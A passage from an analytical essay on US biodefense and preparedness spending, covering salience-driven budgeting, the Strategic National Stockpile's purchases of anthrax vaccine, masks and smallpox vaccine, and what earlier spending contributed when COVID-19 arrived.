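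More recent data show a similar bias. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage of foreign disasters rose strongly with the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

The relief study is the best evidence that attention itself affects government spending, rather than both following the severity of an event. But the decisions it covers were small and quick. Until 2002, a declaration let the head of the US mission spend up to $25,000, and further aid was decided later. A congressional vote on a programme costing billions takes months and involves hearings, lobbyists and agency plans. News coverage might matter less in Congress, or it might matter more because members, unlike ambassadors, face re-election.

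### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the electoral incentive by matching federal disaster spending in the 3,141 US counties with the presidential vote from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so a county's long-standing preference for one party doesn't affect the result. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but, on average, not for preparedness spending such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

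Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented an average of more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. An additional dollar might have prevented less, but it would have to prevent far less before more spending stopped being worthwhile.

Voters don't notice preparedness spending because it is dull to report and its benefits may arrive after the president who paid for it has left office. Nobody can see the flood damage that a levee prevented. Another explanation has little to do with attention. Voters may simply like receiving cheques, and most relief money in the data went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness mostly paid for things that a whole community shared.

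The biodefense record only partly fits this finding, because Congress kept funding preparedness without another attack. The anthrax letters may have made preparing for bioterrorism look like a response to something that had already happened, and voters do reward that kind of spending. This would also help explain why funding for health departments, whose work is mostly invisible when it succeeds, fared worse than total biodefense funding.

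### Research money and the burden of disease

Research budgets are a harder test of whether salience matters, since NIH employs experts who know the death statistics. Mizgerd (2006), in *Lung Infection*, compared some of its spending in 2004, when its health research cost about $28 billion:

| NIH research area, 2004 | $ millions |
|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 2,850 |
| Biodefense | 1,630 |
| Smallpox | 324 |
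| Lung infections | 287 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases other than HIV | 237 |

Lung infections, chiefly pneumonia and influenza, accounted for more than 6% of the world's disease burden in 2002, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. That was more than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis or malaria. Biodefense received almost six times as much money as lung infections. Smallpox, which had not killed an American in decades, also received more money than lung infections.

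The comparison with sexually transmitted diseases suggests that fear of terrorism was not the only cause. In wealthy countries, lung infections caused seven times as much disease as sexually transmitted diseases but received about a sixth as much research money per unit of disease burden. Private donors also overlooked lung infections. Of the 20 largest American charities for specific diseases, nine dealt with cancer and none with lung infections. Mizgerd suspects that people find it easier to rally against a single microbe, such as HIV or the smallpox virus, than against the many that cause pneumonia.

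Mizgerd was arguing for more money for research on lung infections, and a few comparisons can't show how closely NIH spending follows disease overall. The categories are also inexact, as he acknowledges. Basic research on immunity, for example, may help against pneumonia even if NIH counts it as biodefense.

A more basic objection is that research money should go where another dollar would achieve the most, which isn't necessarily where the burden of disease is greatest. A common disease may offer few promising projects while a rarer one offers many. HIV may be an example. Among the richest populations, the healthy life lost to HIV fell by more than half between 1990 and 2002, while the loss to lung infections fell by only 9%. If research produced much of the progress against HIV, its large budget was well spent. But the same figures could equally mean that lung infections needed more research.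 The mismatch between funding and burden is a good reason to ask what another dollar would achieve in each field, but it isn't enough to show which field should get more.

### Wrong level, wrong mix, wrong timing

Salience can distort a budget in three ways. The total can be too large or too small. A reasonable total can go to the wrong threats or the wrong kinds of work. And the money can arrive at the wrong time, even if the average over many years is about right.

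The right level of spending is the hardest to judge, because attention sometimes brings money to risks that would otherwise be neglected. A harm that has never happened has no death statistics, so a budget based strictly on recorded deaths would give it nothing. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people with forecasting or subject expertise debated such dangers. The median probability they gave to a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 was 1.5% among people with strong forecasting records and 8% among subject experts. Since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, the expected loss is at least 1.2 million deaths on the first estimate and 6.4 million on the second. Both estimates are guesses, but even the lower one would justify some spending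 before such a pathogen appears.

A frightening event may push spending towards the right level. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often overcome public apathy about real problems, and Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of past disasters. This is a fair defence of the early biodefense budgets, but it cannot show that the increase was the right size, because a public that neglects probability would demand much the same response to a very unlikely threat as to a likely one.

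The evidence on how spending is divided is stronger than the evidence on the total, because some comparisons don't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. For example, whether the Olympics are on should not affect which flood victims get help. Healy and Malhotra's results also suggest that the government could have prevented more damage by moving some money from relief to preparedness, whatever the right total was. Comparing biodefense with pneumonia research is harder because the answer depends on how likely an attack is.

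Spending on risks can be badly timed, rising after a crisis and then falling. Public health specialists often call this the cycle of panic and neglect. According to research that Sunstein cites, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. Governments appear to behave similarly. *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* (Cicero, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) summarizes discussions among current and former officials and experts from six countries. One participant recalled that SARS had drawn regional attention to biosecurity in 2003, but that funding and support had since declined. Another described money moving from biosecurity to chemical and nuclear threats after events in Syria, Britain and North Korea.

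Success can also lead to cuts, because officials may conclude that the threat has gone when a programme prevents an outbreak. The evidence for this comes from people who work in biosecurity and would naturally like steadier funding, but the practical problems they describe are plausible. Staff lose skills without regular training and supplies expire, so the next emergency requires larger and more hurried spending. Mizgerd makes a similar point about the president's request for $7.1 billion to fight avian influenza, arguing that the government needed so much at once partly because it had neglected lung infections for years.

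US biodefense spending only partly followed the cycle of panic and neglect. Total spending held up after the panic passed, but the government neglected grants to health departments and hospitals.

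## What the national stockpile bought: anthrax vaccine, masks and smallpox vaccine

The Strategic National Stockpile is a reserve of drugs, vaccines and equipment that the federal government can send to states in an emergency. Congress first funded it in 1998, and most details of its contents and locations are secret. Healthcare Dive reported that HHS spent about $5 billion on stockpile supplies unrelated to COVID-19 between 2015 and 2021. According to *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Wyatt, 2023), three-quarters of the non-COVID spending on medical countermeasures in those years went to smallpox and anthrax. Smallpox had been extinct outside laboratories since the late 1970s, and nobody in the United States had died in an anthrax attack since 2001.

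Those totals can't show that officials chose badly, because a stockpile exists for events that rarely happen. The histories of anthrax vaccine, masks and smallpox vaccine are better evidence of whether they did.

### How a product enters the stockpile

For most biodefense products, buying starts with the material threat declaration that BioShield requires. Homeland Security has made one for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, plague and Ebola, among others. Health officials then decide how much of each product the country should hold. BARDA often makes the first purchases with BioShield money. Once the FDA approves a product, the stockpile can take over buying it with its own annual budget.

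Officials set requirements without a budget limit. ASPR acknowledges in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that appropriations have "never been sufficient to meet all PHEMCE requirements", so someone must rank the products. The law requires HHS to review the stockpile's contents against current threats every year. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) that HHS had not completed the reviews for fiscal 2020 to 2022 and had relied on earlier ones.

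Vaccines and drugs also expire. If a vaccine lasts four years, keeping a constant stock means replacing a quarter of it every year, so once the government decides to stock a product, it has to keep buying it indefinitely. ASPR lists 13 products that BARDA has recently handed to the stockpile or expects to hand over by 2029. It puts the cost of replacing them at $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* includes $938 million for the entire stockpile. Each product that BARDA develops successfully can therefore add a permanent cost to the stockpile's budget, which is separate from BARDA's. If the stockpile's budget can't cover that cost, a product with no other buyers may disappear, and the government loses what it spent developing it.

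### Anthrax vaccine and the single supplier

In 2004 the only licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States was BioThrax. The company now called Emergent BioSolutions had bought the licence and an ageing factory from the State of Michigan in 1998 for $25 million. HHS wanted a more modern vaccine and chose VaxGen, which agreed to supply 75 million doses, the first 25 million within two years.

*Project BioShield* (GAO, 2007) blamed both HHS and VaxGen for the contract's failure. HHS officials said they had been 80% to 90% confident of success, but this was a subjective judgement about a vaccine at a very early stage. VaxGen's executives knew their chances were limited and signed anyway, partly because they had few other sources of money. The FDA had not yet worked out what data it would need before allowing emergency use. The Federation of American Scientists reported that VaxGen lost about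 $175 million of its own money, and thought this kind of risk explained why no large drug company had bid.

Emergent campaigned against VaxGen throughout. It paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million between 2004 and June 2007, according to CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine*, and they warned that Emergent might stop making BioThrax. The problems GAO found could have ended VaxGen's contract even without the lobbying. Once the contract ended, the government had only one supplier of anthrax vaccine.

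Each price in this table is the contract's value divided by the number of doses. The VaxGen figures come from GAO. The others come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*, Defense Daily, Powers's *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract* (2011), and the trade magazine GEN.

| Contract | Doses (millions) | Value ($ millions) | Price per dose |
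|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen, 2004 (cancelled) | 75 | 877.5 | $11.70 |
| Emergent, 2005 | 5 | 123 | $24.60 |
| Emergent, running to September 2010 | 18.75 | 400 | $21.33 |
| Emergent, 2011 (maximum) | 44.75 | 1,250 | $27.93 |
| Emergent, 2016 | 29.4 | 911 | $30.99 |

VaxGen never delivered, so its low price doesn't prove that Emergent overcharged. Emergent's own 1998 price, about $3.35 a dose, is a better comparison. The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an 'Extraordinary Burden' on the U.S.'s Troubled Stockpile* (2021) reports that the company made a gross profit margin of about 75% on the vaccine over 15 years. Emergent replied that the vaccine and factory had needed large, overdue investments. The House Oversight Committee (2021) also objected that Emergent raised its price when the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four. That complaint is weaker, since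 a dose that lasts a third longer is worth more to a buyer who must replace expired stock.

The Times calculated that anthrax vaccine accounted for more than 40% of the stockpile's budget from 2010 to 2018. The budget averaged $560 million a year, so the vaccine cost at least $224 million a year on average.

The quantity is harder to defend than the price. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefense adviser to President George W. Bush, told the Times that officials arrived at 75 million doses at a meeting in the months after the 2001 attacks. Nobody there could imagine terrorists hitting more than three cities at once. Three large cities had about 25 million people, and each person would need three doses. The officials meant this as a starting point. In 2007, GAO found no objective basis for the 75 million doses in VaxGen's contract. Because the vaccine has a four-year shelf life, keeping that many in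 stock would mean buying 18.75 million a year. At $28 each, those would cost $525 million, almost the whole stockpile budget. The government never reached that level, and by 2016 it was buying about nine million doses a year.

The vaccine was also a second line of defence. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and antibiotics work well if people get them quickly. IEM, a disaster-preparedness firm working for the government, estimated in 2007 that giving people antibiotics immediately after a large outdoor attack would reduce serious illness by more than 80%, and that adding the vaccine would reduce it by only a further 4%. Emergent said the study did not reflect all the research, but IEM updated it regularly until 2016 and got similar results.

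Officials tried to buy less anthrax vaccine. In 2013 a group from Homeland Security and the health agencies concluded that a smaller stock would cover a range of plausible attacks. Government researchers also found that two doses protected people almost as well as three. The stockpile's managers recommended cuts in 2015, but Senate appropriators objected and the government bought $300 million worth. In June 2016 CDC announced that the next contract would be for about six million doses a year. Over four years that would still have built a stock of 24 million, enough for 12 million people at two doses each. Emergent lobbied Congress and warned officials that it might have to close factories. BARDA then spent another $100 million on the vaccine, using a budget meant for developing new products. A year later Emergent spent about $200 million in cash to acquire a smallpox vaccine and an anthrax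 treatment that the stockpile was already buying.

Officials could not count on cutting the order and raising it again later, because a cut might have closed the only licensed factory, and replacing it would have taken years. They had to choose between buying more vaccine than they wanted and risking having none. Richard Hatchett, who took part in the calls with Emergent, said that in this situation "the customer needs the partner to survive". Emergent depended on the government just as heavily, but it knew its own finances and the officials could not easily check them. Cutting the order was also politically risky. Nicole Lurie, who led preparedness at HHS under President Obama, recalled a Republican Congress accusing the administration of being soft on terrorism.

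A second supplier would have made cuts much safer, and for a time the government paid to develop competing vaccines. In 2019 Robert Kadlec, who had succeeded Lurie and had once been a paid consultant to Emergent, decided to buy Emergent's new vaccine before the FDA had licensed it. HHS stopped funding the competitors. Kadlec argued that Emergent's vaccine was further along and that needing two doses instead of three would free a third of the money. Both arguments were reasonable, but the decision left the government with one supplier again.

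The government could have avoided some of the cost without reducing the stock. The Defense Department was vaccinating troops with BioThrax, so it could have used the stockpile's older doses before they expired. GAO recommended a shared inventory in 2007, when vaccine worth more than $100 million a year was about to start expiring. Officials agreed in principle but cited legal and funding obstacles.

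Spending on the vaccine now seems to be falling. ASPR projects $30 million a year for Emergent's newer vaccine through 2029, less than a seventh of the yearly spending in the 2010s. It lowered its earlier estimates because they did not match past budgets or manufacturing levels.

### The masks nobody replaced

N95 respirators are tight-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government sent out about 85 million of them from the stockpile, most of its supply, and did not replace them. The stockpile held 12 million when the new coronavirus arrived in early 2020. HHS estimated at the time that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year.

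Officials knew about the gap. A review they ordered after the 2009 pandemic warned in 2010 that one threat was taking too large a share of the money, and it recommended spending more on products with several uses, including reusable masks, ventilators and diagnostic tests. In 2015 the government approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95s with whatever money remained after higher-priority purchases, but according to the Times, there was never any left.

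This way of setting priorities was itself a mistake. If officials must fill the top requirement before buying anything else, and that requirement is too large for the budget, everything below it gets nothing, however cheap or useful it is. Officials should have compared the last million doses of anthrax vaccine with the first ten million masks. N95s cost roughly a dollar each before COVID-19, so replacing all 85 million would have cost about as much as five months of anthrax vaccine. Masks deteriorate too, but replacing that many every five years would have cost only $17 million a year.

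Even a full replacement would have left the stockpile with less than 3% of the 3.5 billion masks that HHS thought the country might need. But a reserve is most valuable in the weeks or months before American factories can increase production, and the 2015 plan was only meant to cover that period.

There was a reasonable case for ranking masks below anthrax vaccine, because hospitals buy their own masks, while nobody would make anthrax vaccine for civilians without a government order. But the ordinary market is a poor safeguard in a pandemic, when every hospital wants more masks at the same time. Mask makers also had less influence because they had plenty of other customers, so they could not say that the country would lose its supply if the stockpile stopped buying.

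Kadlec asked the White House for money for masks in 2018 and did not get it. "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s," he said after leaving office. He oversaw both purchases but was unwilling to reduce the anthrax vaccine supply to pay for masks. The House Oversight Committee concluded that vaccine spending contributed to the shortages of 2020. Its letter relied heavily on Times reporting, so it is not independent confirmation, but Kadlec's own account supports the conclusion. The evidence of crowding out is stronger here than for state health departments, because both products came out of the same budget.

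### Smallpox vaccine, from the 2003 campaign to mpox

In December 2002, with war in Iraq approaching, President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate American civilians against smallpox. The government would first vaccinate about 500,000 health workers who volunteered, then as many as 10 million health and emergency workers. Vaccination began in January 2003. By the end of October, fewer than 38,000 people had taken part, about 8% of the initial target of 500,000.

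The vaccine contained a live virus related to smallpox. Doctors already knew it could seriously harm people with eczema or weak immune systems, but they were less prepared for heart problems. CDC's review of the campaign lists 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or the sac around it, about one per 1,800 people vaccinated, and 10 cases of heart attack or angina. Three people died after vaccination, but it was never clear that the vaccine caused their deaths.

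CDC began excluding people with heart disease in March. Many hospitals had refused to take part, and Congress did not pass a law to compensate injured volunteers until April. Troops in Iraq found no smallpox. In June CDC's vaccine advisers recommended against expanding the campaign, which then faded. The government had asked health workers to accept a measurable risk without ever saying how likely a smallpox attack was, and most declined.

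Storing the vaccine carries no such medical risk, and people can still benefit if they are vaccinated in the first few days after exposure to smallpox. A stockpile and a plan for using it quickly therefore offered much of the campaign's protection without harming anyone in advance.

The side effects did strengthen the case for a safer vaccine. HHS chose Jynneos, which the Danish company Bavarian Nordic makes from a virus that cannot multiply in human cells. In 2007 the department agreed to pay $500 million for 20 million doses, or $25 each. Those doses later expired, and officials put off replacing most of them while they waited for a longer-lasting freeze-dried version.

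Mpox, a disease caused by a relative of the smallpox virus, began spreading in the United States in May 2022. The stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses of the smallpox vaccine Jynneos. The government owned more than a million other doses in Denmark, but it could not ship many of them until the FDA had inspected a factory. About 30,000 Americans caught mpox within a year. US studies estimated that two doses of Jynneos reduced the risk of catching mpox by 66% to 89%.

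A vaccine bought in case of a bioterrorist attack became the main vaccine against a natural outbreak of mpox. This was only partly luck, because the smallpox and mpox viruses are closely related and the FDA had licensed Jynneos for both diseases in 2019. It helped most to have a tested, licensed vaccine and a company that could make more of it. The millions of doses in the original stock were already gone, and the stockpile's much larger supply of older smallpox vaccine helped little because of its side effects.

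We shouldn't expect this from every dedicated purchase. Anthrax has no close relative that is likely to cause a human epidemic. The recent civilian uses of the vaccine that ASPR reports, in Wyoming in 2024 and Utah in 2026, were for people who may have been exposed while examining dead cattle.

ASPR plans to spend $120 million a year on Jynneos from 2027, after BARDA has bought the freeze-dried version. ASPR also continues to buy the older vaccine and a treatment for its complications. Emergent won a contract worth about $54 million for that treatment in March 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*).

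### Unused insurance and the 2010 reserve dispute

Defenders of the stockpile can fairly compare it to insurance. A family has not wasted its premiums if its house never burns down. Similarly, the anthrax vaccine should be judged by what it was worth given the chance of an attack at the time, even though there has not been another one.

Suppose an attack would make 400,000 people seriously ill without treatment, and the vaccine would prevent 4% of those cases, or 16,000. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 each year, the vaccine prevents an expected 160 cases a year, at about $1.4 million each. Federal agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million, so this would be a good purchase if many of those cases were fatal. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, each case costs $14 million to prevent and the purchase looks poor. Even at 1 in 100, the money might have prevented more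 deaths spent on something else.

The argument that nobody else would buy these products is also correct, but it only justifies buying enough to keep a supplier in business. The government could instead buy only the doses it needs and openly pay a company to keep a factory ready. In 2016 it effectively paid for Emergent's survival by ordering more vaccine.

The insurance argument had already come up in 2010, over BioShield's reserve. House Democrats wanted $10 billion to prevent teacher layoffs, and to help offset it their bill took $2 billion from money set aside for bioterrorism and pandemic influenza, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bioterrorism experts condemn a move to cut reserve money*. BioShield had spent about $2 billion of its $5.6 billion in six years. A spokesman for David Obey, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said it had spent nothing for almost a year.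 Former officials, including Kadlec, were furious. The White House threatened to veto the bill, but only because it also cut President Obama's education programmes. The Senate rejected the House version, and the transfer did not go through.

Obey's side was wrong to treat the guarantee money as idle, and taking it would have made later promises less credible. But BioShield had produced few products, and even Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official who opposed the cut, agreed that it had not been effective enough. The critics' most specific warning was about delivering antibiotics, which people exposed to anthrax need within about 48 hours. Kadlec expected distribution to take several days, and a larger reserve for new drugs would not have made it faster. Much of the reserve later went to BARDA's development work anyway.

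### The multiyear budget of July 2026

In ASPR's multiyear budget, the expected $33.5 billion shortfall falls almost entirely in 2027 to 2029. These are the totals for those three years, with flat funding set at the level the President proposed for 2026:

| Agency | Estimated need ($ billions) | If funding stays flat ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 33.2 | 5.3 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 6.5 | 2.3 |
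| NIH | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| CDC | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| FDA | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 53.5 | 20.0 |

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* puts the total need at $53.3 billion, but its yearly figures add up to $53.5 billion. The flat total is slightly too low because Congress gave BARDA and the stockpile more in 2026 than the President had proposed. Using the enacted amounts for those two would add about $2 billion over three years.

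Congress is very unlikely to provide anything close to the larger sum. The agencies made their estimates without considering other demands on the budget, and the President's request is far smaller. ASPR estimates that BARDA needs $13.7 billion for 2027, while the President requested about $1.7 billion for the three funds BARDA draws on. The stockpile's estimated need is $2.1 billion, a little over twice the President's request for it. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a cohesive strategy.

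The split between BARDA and the stockpile could repeat an old problem. BARDA would get five times as much as the stockpile, and any products it developed successfully would need buying and replacing for years. The stockpile's $6.5 billion would not fully cover even its existing requirements. By contrast, the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry trade group, asked Congress to give the stockpile the full $1.588 billion that the previous multiyear plan had estimated for 2026. For BARDA's research and development, it asked for only $1.4 billion of the estimated $8.9 billion. The group may have asked for what it thought Congress would approve, but its request would also suit companies with finished products to sell.

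The government's stated priorities have changed a great deal since the 2010s, but Congress probably won't provide the money they call for. About 65% of the estimated funding need for 2025 to 2029 is for emerging diseases and for products that work against several threats. Pandemic influenza alone accounts for $15.7 billion, while anthrax and smallpox together account for $3.7 billion, or 5% of the total. BARDA says its current funding does not let it buy products for emerging diseases, and BioShield's money is still restricted to declared threats. The 2027 request includes $725 million for BioShield and $654 million for BARDA's research and development. Anthrax and smallpox products make up 44% of the replacement costs for the 13 products moving into the stockpile.

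## What two decades of preparedness spending achieved when COVID-19 arrived

In October 2019, three months before doctors found the first American case of COVID-19, researchers published a ranking of 195 countries by how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States came first, as President Trump pointed out at a press conference on February 26, 2020. A little over two years later, COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans.

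Some of the preparedness spending of the previous two decades helped produce effective vaccines in less than a year, although the spending as a whole can seem to have achieved very little. We have to look at the programmes separately to learn anything useful from the pandemic.

### The country that ranked first

The ranking was the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It combines the answers to 140 questions into a score out of 100 (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). The United States scored 83.5, against an average of 40.2. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, the country came first in five of the six categories, including early detection and rapid response.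 The exception was "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions such as ineffective government and inequality.

The best measure of how countries fared is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected in normal times, because it includes people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, adjusting for differences in age. Of the 57 high-income countries, 40 did better than the United States. Worldwide, the American record was bad but far from the worst. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reproduces estimates from *The Economist* that show more excess deaths per person in Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India than in the United States.

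### Whether the scores predicted deaths

One poor result can't discredit a ranking of 195 countries, so researchers checked whether countries with higher scores generally had fewer deaths. An early study by Haider and colleagues, which used deaths reported up to July 1, 2020, found slightly more deaths per million in countries with higher scores (a correlation of 0.31). After they adjusted for other factors, the score did not predict a country's death rate, but the share of its people aged 65 and over did. Each extra percentage point in that share went with a death rate about 10% higher. The score also had little to do with how soon a country detected its first case, which depended mostly on how many infected air passengers were likely to have arrived from China.

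Early studies of this kind had two serious problems. Countries that test few people report few deaths, and Ledesma and colleagues note that countries with weak testing commonly counted only one in 50 or 100. The results also depended heavily on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, so higher-scoring countries tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also concluded that the early pattern was largely an artefact. High-scoring countries had older populations and earlier epidemics, and other countries misclassified more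 of their COVID-19 deaths.

Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both age and under-reporting. They calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many excess deaths as American rates would predict for a population of its age. Higher index scores were associated with slightly more deaths before the age adjustment, but with fewer after it (correlation −0.39). Among countries with similar income per person, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37).

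Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Many countries have incomplete death records, so researchers have to estimate excess deaths with models. The main result used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When the researchers substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between preparedness and deaths disappeared. Some of them also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website acknowledges, but to their credit they reported the results that went against them. A follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, adjusted reported deaths for missing data and age. Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower death rates 300 days after their first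 case, but the confidence interval just reached zero.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the modelling problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness may come from being rich and well governed. This doesn't show that preparedness had no value, because a modest effect is easy to miss when 59 countries are split into two groups.

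PHCC, a New Zealand public health communication centre, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality except on islands, where the two had no meaningful relationship. This is probably because islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, whatever their score.

None of these studies measured spending. A country can score well because it has a plan and a laboratory network, regardless of what they cost or whether anyone built them to counter bioterrorism. The studies offer some evidence on whether prepared countries did better on average, but estimating what American biodefense money achieved requires tracing how it was spent.

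### How the vaccines came about

The vaccines are the clearest success. Coronaviruses use a protein called the spike to enter cells, and the spike changes shape in the process. A vaccine should teach the immune system to recognize the earlier shape, because once the spike has changed, it is probably too late to stop the infection. However, it is difficult to keep the protein in its earlier shape.

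Scientists learned to stabilize the spike protein in its early shape by working on other viruses. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, trace the idea to respiratory syncytial virus, a common childhood infection for which a vaccine had failed in 1966. Researchers identified the early shape of that virus's equivalent protein in 2013, and that of the spike of HKU1, a human coronavirus, in 2016. Replacing two neighbouring amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, made the early shape much more stable. As *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* explains, this worked for HKU1 and the virus that causes MERS, and the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines use a spike stabilized in its early shape. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had also encouraged NIH scientists to study coronaviruses. When the new virus appeared, they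 and their colleagues characterized its spike within weeks.

Both vaccines carry the instructions for making the spike in messenger RNA (mRNA), which is enclosed in tiny particles of fat. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to modify mRNA so that it did not cause severe inflammation. Canadian public money supported much of the work on the fat particles, and German public money supported BioNTech's founders from the late 1990s.

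Lalani and colleagues estimated the American contribution by identifying the scientists behind the key inventions and then searching for their grants. Between 1985 and 2019, the US government spent $337 million, in 2022 dollars, on work directly related to the mRNA vaccines:

| Agency | $ millions | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 148 | A 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine |
| NIH | 116 | Basic research and early trials |
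| Defense Department | 72 | Vaccine development at CureVac and Moderna |

This is a deliberately low estimate. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in NIH grants with an indirect connection.

*National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) counted a larger total, $1.65 billion in NIH funding across 178 grants still active in 2025. That includes $510 million for COVID-19 projects and $75 million for cancer. The total measures NIH's investment in the field, not what it spent to make the first vaccines possible.

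Most of the Defense Department's share came from its advanced research agency, DARPA, which wanted to protect troops from diseases they might meet abroad. The work had a dual purpose. Moderna (2013), announcing a DARPA award of up to $25 million, described the targets as both emerging diseases and "engineered biological threats". DARPA slightly overstates its own role. DARPA's *ADEPT:PROTECT* credits the programme with the first human trial of an RNA vaccine, in 2019, but CureVac had begun testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013. The 2019 trial tested an antibody treatment, and Moderna paid for it.

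### Operation Warp Speed and the lives saved

Companies usually develop a vaccine in stages and build large factories only after trials succeed, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that began in May 2020, removed much of the financial risk of moving faster. The government backed several vaccines at once, paid for Moderna's trials and some of its manufacturing capacity, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July 2020, it ordered 100 million Pfizer doses for $1.95 billion, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*. The Food and Drug Administration authorized both mRNA vaccines that December.

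BioShield had left VaxGen to bear the risk of failure, but the government shared that risk with Moderna. It could also choose companies with far more money and experience than VaxGen, such as Pfizer.

By March 2022 the US government had spent $31.9 billion on the mRNA vaccines, including $29.2 billion to buy doses. Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, including 1.1 million in the United States. These estimates come from models of what would have happened without vaccines. The true numbers could be much lower, because people might have taken more precautions if there had been no vaccines. But even if the vaccines prevented only a tenth as many American deaths, or 110,000, the cost would be about $290,000 per death prevented, far below the usual federal benchmark of $10 million. This figure overstates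 the cost to Americans, because about half of the doses were for other countries.

### How much would have existed without biodefense money

An mRNA vaccine would probably have arrived even if BARDA and DARPA had never supported the technology. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, BioNTech raised $270 million from investors in 2018 alone, not much less than the American government spent directly on the technology over 35 years. Germany gave BioNTech another $445 million during the pandemic. Pfizer and BioNTech said they took no American government money to develop their vaccine, although they used licensed technology that American taxpayers had helped fund.

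The vaccines are harder to imagine without NIH, but NIH's contribution was only partly biodefense. The spike research grew out of work on a childhood infection, and according to other research cited by Lalani and colleagues, $15 billion spent on HIV vaccines also laid some of the groundwork. However, 85% of NIH's direct funding before the pandemic came from its infectious-disease institute, which also ran most of NIH's biodefense research. Nobody has worked out how many of those grants depended on the growth in biodefense budgets after 2001.

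The earlier money probably mattered most for Moderna, which received support from both DARPA and BARDA. Without it, Moderna might have been slower, and the United States might have had only one mRNA vaccine at first. If vaccines prevented 1.1 million American deaths in a year, or about 90,000 a month, even a short delay could have led to many more deaths. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, BARDA's $148 million Zika award needed to prevent only 15 deaths to be worth its cost. It very likely did, though nobody could have known in 2016 that it would help in this way.

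Biodefense spending also gave the government staff and legal powers it could use in an emergency. The law that created BARDA in 2006 let the government contract with several companies at once. BARDA accounted for $21.8 billion of the mRNA vaccine purchases, and $13.4 billion of that involved the Pentagon's office for chemical and biological defense and the Army's contracting command. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* reports that BARDA supported more than 130 COVID-19 partnerships, which also led to antibody treatments and antiviral drugs. Congress would have needed time to set up a new buying agency in 2020.

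### Testing, laboratories and staff

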